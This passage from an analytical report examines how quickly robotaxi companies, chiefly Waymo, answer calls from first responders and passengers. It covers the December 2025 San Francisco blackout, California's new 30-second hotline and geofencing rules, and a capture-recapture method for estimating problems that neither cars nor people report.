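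The city's own calls are too few to explain the hold times. Spread over five hours, 156 minutes of calls would keep one phone line busy about half the time. Officers at the scene and other agencies presumably called too, and the calls may have bunched together, but San Francisco's dispatchers alone could hardly have overloaded a hotline with several people free to answer it.

### How many people answer

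In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The 70 were the agents on shift, not the total Waymo employs, as KQED described it, so the full staff must be considerably larger.

The 70 include the Event Response Team, but Waymo doesn't say how many of the 70 answer the hotline. The count also dates from two months after the blackout, so we can't infer from it how many agents were working that evening.

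Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was more concerned about where the agents work, and asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference during the blackout. He was probably right. Waymo puts the typical one-way connection delay at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the extra tenth of a second is trivial when a car has been waiting for minutes.

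#### A queue with assumed numbers

A hotline that works well on ordinary days can fail completely in a surge. In a simple example with assumed numbers, not Waymo's, four agents do nothing but answer the line and spend five minutes on each call. Each agent can handle 12 calls an hour, so the team can handle 48.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the chance that a caller has to wait. It assumes that calls arrive independently at random, that their lengths vary randomly around the average, and that nobody hangs up. If *c* is the number of agents and *a* is the average number that the calls keep busy, then:

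X = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1)

At 12 calls an hour, *a* is 1 and *c* is 4. X is 0.056 and the sum is 2.667, so about 2.04% of callers have to wait. The team can clear 36 more calls an hour than it receives, or 0.3 more every 30 seconds. The chance of waiting more than 30 seconds is therefore 2.04% × e^−0.3, or about 1.5%, so the team answers about 98.5% of calls within that time.

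| Calls per hour | Agents busy on average | Answered within 30 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 4 | 98.5% | 2 seconds |
| 24 | 2 of 4 | 86% | 26 seconds |
| 36 | 3 of 4 | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| 44 | 3.7 of 4 | 21% | 12 minutes |

Service becomes poor well before the agents are fully occupied. At 36 calls an hour, each agent is idle a quarter of the time, yet nearly half the callers wait longer than 30 seconds.

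If a blackout brings 96 calls an hour, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. The team can handle only 48 calls an hour, so after one hour 48 callers are waiting, and a new caller would wait about an hour if nobody hangs up. After two hours, the wait would be two hours.

The hotline would need 15 agents, nearly four times as many, to get back above 98.5% at that rate. On a normal day, each of them would be on the phone for about four minutes an hour. A company therefore has an obvious reason to give them other work, such as advising cars, and that will usually work well. But in a blackout, the cars need advice at the same time as people start calling.

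#### What Waymo has changed

Waymo's most useful change since December is probably that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dead traffic signals, so they request help less often. In such an outage, Jain told the hearing, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Fewer cars waiting at junctions should mean fewer calls from passengers, bystanders and first responders. The drawback is that humans check fewer of those crossings. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution but argues that they no longer suit the size of its fleet.

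A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now triggers an internal alert at Waymo so that managers can act sooner. SFCTA records that Waymo has given hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events. It also has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists they can call on.

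Triage should help a fire crew stuck behind a Waymo, but only if someone answers the call and learns that a fire crew is calling. Marking a region as blacked out won't help much in an earthquake, when the traffic lights may work but rubble blocks the road. San Francisco's filing raises this possibility, along with gas leaks and communications failures. The city asked the CPUC to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and rehearse them on request.

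Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for these proceedings to address, because it had already identified improvements. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support is "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queue example supports her distinction. Quick answers on quiet days are almost no evidence of how fast Waymo would answer calls during a surge, and an unannounced drill would be much better evidence.

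### What California now requires

In September 2024, more than a year before the blackout, California's governor approved a law on slow hotlines, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), but its emergency provisions did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted matching rules on 28 April 2026. Some of the rules took effect at once and others later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists 1 July as the effective date of the DMV's emergency provisions, the same date as in the statute.

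| Duty | What the company must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated phone line | Pick up within 30 seconds, at any hour when its cars are on public roads | Emergency response officials |
| Voice link in each car | Connect the caller to a remote human operator within 30 seconds | Emergency response officials near the car |
| Manual override | Give access to any override the car has, and provide training | Law enforcement and firefighters |
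| Emergency geofencing | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message | Emergency response officials |

The law covers only vehicles with no human operator on board. Heavy freight trucks must have the phone line and obey geofencing messages, but they are exempt from the requirements for voice links and overrides.

#### What counts as an answer

A human operator must answer the call; a recorded greeting is not enough. The operator must have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads, and must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The statute joins these powers with "or", so it's unclear whether an operator needs all three. Zoox would have difficulty letting an official move its robotaxi, because it has no steering wheel.

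Someone who can only transfer the call probably doesn't satisfy the law. This could matter for Waymo, whose remote assistance agents transfer first responders to event response staff. If the first person to answer has none of the three powers, the 30 seconds should arguably keep running until the caller reaches someone who does. A company could also answer promptly and then put the caller on hold, which would leave a fire crew no better off than if the call had been answered late. The statute doesn't address that.

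The statute makes no exception for disasters, and it requires the company to "ensure" that calls are answered in time, rather than meet an average. Under a strict reading, the imaginary team of four would break the law about once in every 66 calls on a quiet day. A regulator probably wouldn't punish that, but a 53-minute call would be a flagrant violation. Mahmood called the gap between the two "massive".

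No time limit applies once the call is answered. The operator can answer in ten seconds and then spend half an hour finding a way to move the car. A company that met the 30-second rule could still have delayed the ambulance at Natoma Street by about as long.

The statute also requires companies to "continuously monitor the status" of every vehicle on a public road. Because this duty falls on the company rather than on any person, software can presumably do the monitoring, and Waymo's remote agents may not have to start watching cars for trouble.

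The provision on manual overrides lists law enforcement and firefighters but not paramedics, who may be the ones stuck behind the car. Paramedics can still call the hotline and ask for permission to move the car. The omission may be an oversight, because the officials who can use the hotline include "first responders."

#### Emergency geofencing

An official can identify the area to avoid by address, junction or coordinates, and can send the message by any commonly available means. The official must state in the message how long the restriction lasts, and officials can extend it. An agency that wants to use the system must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to begin.

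The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the movement of the cars. The DMV's press release sounds stricter, saying that cars inside the zone must leave and no more may enter. It warns that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute, and the department agreed to change its definition of an "avoidance area" so that it requires the company to issue a direction. A company whose car receives the direction but stays stuck could therefore argue that it has complied.

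On Grant Avenue, the limit would have run out at 5:34 pm, two minutes before the first fire unit arrived. A prompt instruction might have kept a moving Waymo off the street, but it wouldn't have helped with a car already waiting for a remote agent at a traffic light that was out. It's unclear from San Francisco's account whether this car was moving or waiting. City officials asked Waymo in March to connect their avoid-the-area messages directly to its software. At the hearing, Cooper couldn't commit to that but said the company was willing to discuss it.

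#### How the state can enforce this

The new section of the law sets no fine for a late answer. Instead, a company must certify that it complies fully before the DMV can renew or reinstate its permit, or let it expand where and how its cars operate. A company that wants to grow has reason to take this seriously, but it certifies its own compliance. The DMV can also now limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it.

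Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice seems unsuited to unanswered calls, because it covers violations by a vehicle while its automated driving system is driving, not a company's failure to answer the phone.

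Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have kept to the 30-second limit since July, because the statute doesn't require them to report or publish answering times. The DMV's summary of its new data requirements mentions system failures, hard braking, collisions, mileage and immobilised vehicles, but not the hotline. The data on immobilised vehicles should still help, since the DMV's definition covers driverless cars that a person has to come and drive away.

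Cities could measure the rest themselves. San Francisco reconstructed its December calls from records it keeps for other purposes, and a dispatcher could time a weekly test call. One or two test calls during a major incident would be more informative, but dispatchers probably wouldn't have time to make them.

The April rules also set qualification and training standards for remote staff, which the California DMV applies to companies with permits for commercial service and to those still testing. Better training may help operators resolve calls faster, but each operator can still answer only one call at a time.

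### Federal and Texas rules

NHTSA's July 2026 demand, also reported in Moon (2026), *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, is mainly about how the cars behave. News reports of it don't mention how fast calls must be answered. Keeping cars out of first responders' way is better than quickly answering calls about cars that are in it. But the demand is not a regulation, so its force depends on what the agency does if the companies' solutions fall short.

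Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. Its summary gives no deadline in seconds for answering a call. A company could set one in its emergency plan, but that would protect responders less than a limit that applies to every company.

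California's limits would be a clear improvement on what other officials have described. Responders told NHTSA that they had waited up to three minutes for an answer, while California's limit for answering a call is 30 seconds. California also sets a two-minute limit for a geofencing instruction, compared with the gap of about half an hour after the Austin shooting.

### Passengers and bystanders

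California's statute sets no answering time for calls from passengers or bystanders. Its definition of an emergency response official "includes, but is not limited to" dispatchers, police officers and first responders. That wording might cover a transit controller trying to free a bus, but it would be hard to apply to a commuter stuck behind a Waymo.

A bystander who dials 911 benefits somewhat, because the dispatcher can use the 30-second line. Someone who dials 311 may not, because the statute doesn't mention 311 staff. In the December blackout, SFMTA traced 32 of its 42 incidents to 311 calls and only seven to 911. The city could have 311 staff pass every report to the dispatchers, but that would give the dispatchers more work on their busiest nights.

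The CPUC is the main regulator for passengers. In January 2026 it asked Waymo what remote support riders have and how they reach it, but not how quickly anyone answers. Waymo described the car's screen, the app and its support staff without giving an answering time. Companies also file passenger safety plans with the CPUC, and Waymo filed an update to its plan that same month. A company could commit to an answering time in such a plan, but the commitment would cover only its own passengers.

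There is a reasonable case for putting emergency crews first, because blocking an ambulance can lead to a death, and a 30-second guarantee for every rider would also cover calls that aren't urgent, such as questions about the air conditioning. But a passenger whose car is heading the wrong way down a road is in more immediate danger than most officials who ring the hotline, and may be the only person who knows about it. Regulators could set a time limit only for passengers' emergency calls, which would be easiest in cars that already have a separate emergency button, like Zoox's.

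Until then, a passenger in California has a stronger legal claim to a quick answer if they call 911 and ask the dispatcher to phone the company than if they press the car's support button.

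## How often people notice what the vehicle missed

The public record does not establish what share of all help for robotaxis begins with a passenger, bystander or first responder, or what share of these people's calls concern a problem for which the car had not requested help. The two shares could be very different. If cars send thousands of routine requests, people's calls could be a small fraction of the total even if most of them report something the car missed.

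### Four possible outcomes

When a robotaxi needs help, the car may or may not ask for it, and a person may or may not call.

| | A person called | Nobody called |
|---|---|---|
| **The vehicle asked** | Both asked | Only the vehicle asked |
| **The vehicle did not ask** | Only a person asked | Neither asked |

An automatic alert counts here as the vehicle asking, because staff learn of the problem without anyone having to call.

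The share of people's calls that reveal a problem the car hadn't raised is the number of "only a person" events divided by the number of all events that people called about. The share of help that begins with a person is harder to work out because, when both a person and the car request help, it depends on which request came first. A passenger might press Support two seconds before the car sends its own request, or 20 minutes afterwards.

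The car and the person may also request help with different problems. A car at a dark traffic light may have requested an agent's help in deciding whether it can cross, while the fire crew behind it wants it out of the street. "Both asked" is a fair label for this case, but the car's request contained nothing about the fire.

If neither the vehicle nor a person asks for help, there may be no record of the problem. For example, a car could fail to detect a lane closure at night and drive through it without anyone seeing.

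### What the companies withhold

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles had remote assistance sessions, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office's first listed finding is that all seven refused to disclose how often staff step in.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing their rates of help requests. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but in its letter to Markey it called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its cars, which resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure these things in a standard way, so its numbers could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies", and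 offered a private briefing. Tesla skipped the question in its numbered answers and made a general claim of trade secrecy at the end. The letters from Motional and Zoox give no rate and no specific reason for omitting it.

May Mobility has a point about comparisons between companies. Waymo's cars send some requests when they could proceed with confidence, so Waymo would look worse than a company whose cars send requests only when stuck. That is a reason to agree on a definition, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish its own trend. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but it gave no figure that anyone could check.

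Even full answers to Senator Markey's questions would not have shown how often people notice what a car missed, because he asked about remote assistance sessions, which the car usually opens, and not about calls from passengers or the police. His office has since announced that he is drafting legislation with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Such a law would help answer this question only if it required companies to record who reported each problem and when.

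### What cities write down

City records have the opposite gap. They contain people's reports but nothing about what the car had already sent to its operator.

San Francisco's records from 2023 come largely from staff whose work the cars disrupted. Tandon and colleagues cite them to show that robotaxis blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes and stopped in front of buses and streetcars. They describe the unplanned stops as repeated but give no count. They also cite a court case about the North Beach neighbourhood, where around ten robotaxis stopped in the traffic lanes at the same time and couldn't clear the road. These records are biased towards stops that get in the way of city workers, so a car stranded on an empty street at 3 am would probably not appear in them.

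The state didn't have a matching list from the companies in 2023 either. California didn't yet require detailed reports of stops without a collision, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

Austin publishes an incident log that the city's transportation staff compile from other departments and 311 requests. They update it weekly and leave out incidents posted only on social media, according to the city's *Autonomous Vehicles* web page, which links to the log. The Texas Tribune counted 230 entries by 9 March 2026, and The Austin Chronicle later reported 248. Dallas Observer (2026) reported 31 for 2026 alone, two of them about cars that failed to stop for a school bus.

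Many of these entries are not requests for help. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) mentions residents who complained about cars idling on their streets all night. The neighbours had a real grievance, but a parked car with nothing wrong doesn't need to contact anyone. Entries also depend on where the police are. As of December 2024, the city had 19 reports about Waymo, three of them from officers on 19 October, when the city was hosting a big college football game and a Formula 1 weekend. In one, a Waymo partly blocked a junction and stopped an escorted bus from getting through. Road closures and crowds probably caused the cars more trouble than usual, but there were also more officers there to report it.

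Even a report of a stuck car may not have brought help. Austin tells witnesses to call 911 about a dangerous situation and 311 about anything else, and its staff pass information about safety risks to the companies. San Francisco now tells people who fill in its *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* form that it will use their reports in discussions with regulators and companies. Neither city's log records whether the operator heard about the problem while it was still happening.

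The list in Tandon and colleagues' paper on minimal risk conditions is smaller, with 11 entries drawn from news stories, a legislative hearing, city documents and a court case. Five of the entries come from coverage of the hearing. Some describe a pattern, such as cars that "stop suddenly", and one concerns a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. The paper sorts the incidents by whether perception, planning or control went wrong, which suits its argument about designing better cars. The list has no column for who raised the alarm. It would also be unlikely to include a stop that a passenger reported and an agent fixed in a minute.

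### What California's companies report

Companies give California much better data on stops. The CPUC's 2024 decision covers "stoppage events", the measure used in Waymo's blackout figures. Companies report fleet totals for stops of at least 30 seconds and details of each stop of at least two minutes.

The company must report the vehicle's identification number, the coordinates, the start and end times, whether a passenger was on board, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus or an emergency crew. If staff had to go to the car, the company must also report when they set out and when they arrived. But none of the required fields records who first reported the problem or whether the car had asked for help, so the entries can be identical whether the car sent a request itself or staff learned of the problem from a motorist.

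These reports also omit failures that people may be best placed to notice, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road or circling a parking lot, because these aren't stoppage events. They leave out most routine requests too, since an agent normally responds to a Waymo's request within seconds and most end before the 30-second threshold.

The CPUC could have collected data better suited to estimating how often people notice what the vehicle missed. Its staff had proposed reports on every minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stops that needed manual retrieval, while San Francisco argued that data on every request for remote assistance could be useful. The commission chose a requirement between these positions that kept the number of reports manageable.

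The decision requires companies to report individual complaints, including those about blocked lanes, with the vehicle's number, the time and the place. CPUC staff could check how many of those complaints match a stoppage event. The count would be only a rough guide, since a complaint about a stop isn't necessarily a call for help and may arrive a week later. The state's newer rules add reports of system failures, according to Inside Global Tech, and these might show whether a car had detected its own fault.

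Outsiders can't do the matching because Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly stoppage data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo wouldn't discuss its blackout figures in public at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed its blackout total but said it still claimed confidentiality for the regular reports.

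#### Two lists from one night

The December 2025 blackout in San Francisco is the closest thing to a public test, because Waymo's log and the city's records cover the same evening. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and SFMTA found 42 incidents in the city's records. The city counted multiple calls about the same incident as one and excluded general complaints with no location.

If each of the 42 incidents matches a single stop on Waymo's list, people told the city about less than 3% of the stops. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since about a quarter of the incidents involved more than one car and the city's records are incomplete. Passengers and bystanders who called Waymo directly don't appear in the city's count.

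The two totals can't show how many of the 42 incidents involved a car that had not requested help. It could be none of them or nearly all. The city has the incidents' approximate places and times, and the CPUC has Waymo's detailed report, so CPUC staff could probably match many of the incidents in a few days. SFMTA proposed that city staff and the companies review the stops together, but SFMTA doesn't have access to the detailed data.

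### Estimating what nobody reported

If someone did match two such lists, they could also use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many problems neither list contains. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked.

Suppose that in one month a city's robotaxis ask for help in 900 events, people call about 120 events, and 90 events are on both lists. These numbers are assumed and don't describe any real fleet. The cars asked for help in 90 of the 120 events that people called about, or 75%. If those 120 are a fair sample of all events, the cars asked in 75% of all events too, so 900 is 75% of the total:

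estimated total = 900 × 120 ÷ 90 = 1,200

| Outcome | Events |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle asked | 810 |
| Both asked | 90 |
| Only a person asked | 30 |
| Neither asked (estimated) | 270 |

The two lists together contain 930 different events, which leaves 270 unreported. People alone reported 30 of the 930 events, or 3.2%, but those 30 are 25% of the events that people called about. A company could accurately quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one.

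The share of help that begins with a person would be at least 3.2%, and could be as high as 12.9% if people also called first in all 90 shared events.

#### When the lists are not independent

The estimate of 270 assumes that people are equally likely to call whether or not the car has asked for help, which is unlikely to be exactly true in practice. In the example, people call in 10% of events in both cases, 90 of the 900 where the car asked for help and 30 of the 300 where it didn't.

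A car that stops in a busy junction is likely both to request help and to prompt someone to call, while a car that drifts through a closed lane at night may do neither. The conspicuous stops make the overlap between the lists look reassuringly large. Splitting the same 900 requests and 120 calls into two groups, again with assumed numbers, and estimating each group separately shows the effect.

| | Vehicle asked | Person called | Both | Estimated total |
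|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous stops | 320 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Less visible events | 580 | 20 | 10 | 1,160 |
| All events | 900 | 120 | 90 | 1,560 |

The totals on the two lists haven't changed, but the estimate of unreported events has risen from 270 to 630, of which 570 are in the less visible group. An analyst who ignored the difference between the groups would miss more than half of the unreported events.

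The estimate can also be too high. If a car that has requested help plays a message that help is coming, people nearby may decide not to call, which makes the overlap too small. If the car's request halved the odds that someone would also call, there would be 135 unreported events instead of 270.

The 3.2% and 25% figures use only reported events, so they don't depend on the two lists being independent. They are accurate only if the lists are matched correctly, which is hard when callers say only that "a Waymo" is stuck. If an analyst failed to match ten of the 90 shared events, the "only a person" group would grow from 30 to 40, and its share of people's calls would rise from 25% to 33%.

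San Francisco's blackout figures allow one crude calculation of this kind, though it compares reports from two groups of people, not reports from people with reports from cars. Of the city's 42 incidents, 32 came from 311 calls, and 13 came from 911 calls, fire department leaders and transit operators together. Those add up to 45, so three incidents apparently reached the city both ways. The formula then gives 32 × 13 ÷ 3, or about 139 incidents, more than three times as many as the city recorded. An overlap of three is far too small to rely on, since one more match would cut the estimate to 104 and one fewer would raise it to 208. The result is consistent with SFMTA's view that it undercounted badly.

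### Where the known cases fall

The best-documented cases can be sorted by the same four outcomes, but the public record often lacks the fact needed to classify them.

| Case | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car without headlights, San Francisco, 2022 | Only a person | Police noticed that the car was dark and pulled it over |
| Empty cars on Battleview Drive, Atlanta | Probably only people | Each car seemed to be driving without difficulty |
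| Cruise crash, San Francisco, 2023 | Both | The car contacted staff at once, and responders later asked for it to stay still |
| Mike Johns, Scottsdale | Only the vehicle, if the alert was automatic | Staff called him after a notification |
| School bus, Austin, January 2026 | Only the vehicle | The car asked, and there is no record of anyone calling |
| Interstate 280, California | Probably only the vehicle | Remote staff had already tried to help, and the 911 call presumably came from Waymo |
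| Tyler Crawford, Austin | **Undecided** | He called, but nobody has published whether the car had asked |
| Nueces Street, Austin shooting | **Undecided** | An officer scanned the code, but the car's own requests are unknown |
| Sixth and Guadalupe, Austin shooting | **Undecided** | Responders called about several cars whose requests are unknown |
| Two Waymos at a traffic light, California | **Undecided** | At least two people called 911, but Waymo's side is missing |
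| San Francisco blackout | **Undecided** for each stop | Many cars were waiting for answers, but nobody has matched them with the callers |

People raised the alarm in eight of these 11 cases. Five of the eight are undecided, and the remaining three are far too few to calculate a share from. Waymo could resolve most of the undecided cases by publishing when the car first requested help.

The table has no events under "neither asked", as expected, because such events come to light only if someone was keeping a record for another reason. The school bus violations that Austin's school district documented may include some, since a car can pass a bus without asking for help and be gone before a parent could find a number to call. Records like these could serve as a third list in a capture–recapture study, and would be especially valuable for events that last only seconds.

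### Blind spots and duplicate calls

One view is that people's calls reveal problems the software fails to detect. Koopman's warning about confused cars fits this view, as do the headlights in San Francisco and the procession of empty cars in Atlanta. In the worked example, people called about only 30 of the 300 events that the cars missed, or one in ten. A company that dismissed those calls because they were only 3% of its workload would discard its best evidence about the other 270 events.

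The opposing view is that most callers report stops the company already knows about. People are much more likely to call about a stopped car than a moving one, because a stopped car is in their way and they have time to find a phone. Cars often stop because their software has detected a problem, as many of Waymo's did during the blackout.

The second view is probably right about most calls, because stationary cars generate so many of them, but the first is probably right about most calls concerning a car that is moving and doing something wrong. A car that had detected it was on the wrong side of the road, for example, would presumably have tried to stop. This judgement is based on how the cars work and a handful of cases, and matched records could easily overturn it.

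A call about a stop the company already knows about can still be useful. During the blackout, a dispatcher who got through could have told Waymo which of the waiting cars was blocking an ambulance.

A high share of duplicate reports is also no reason for staff to answer more slowly. In the example, three out of four of the events that people call about already appear on the company's screens, but staff can't tell which ones until they answer the call and find the car.
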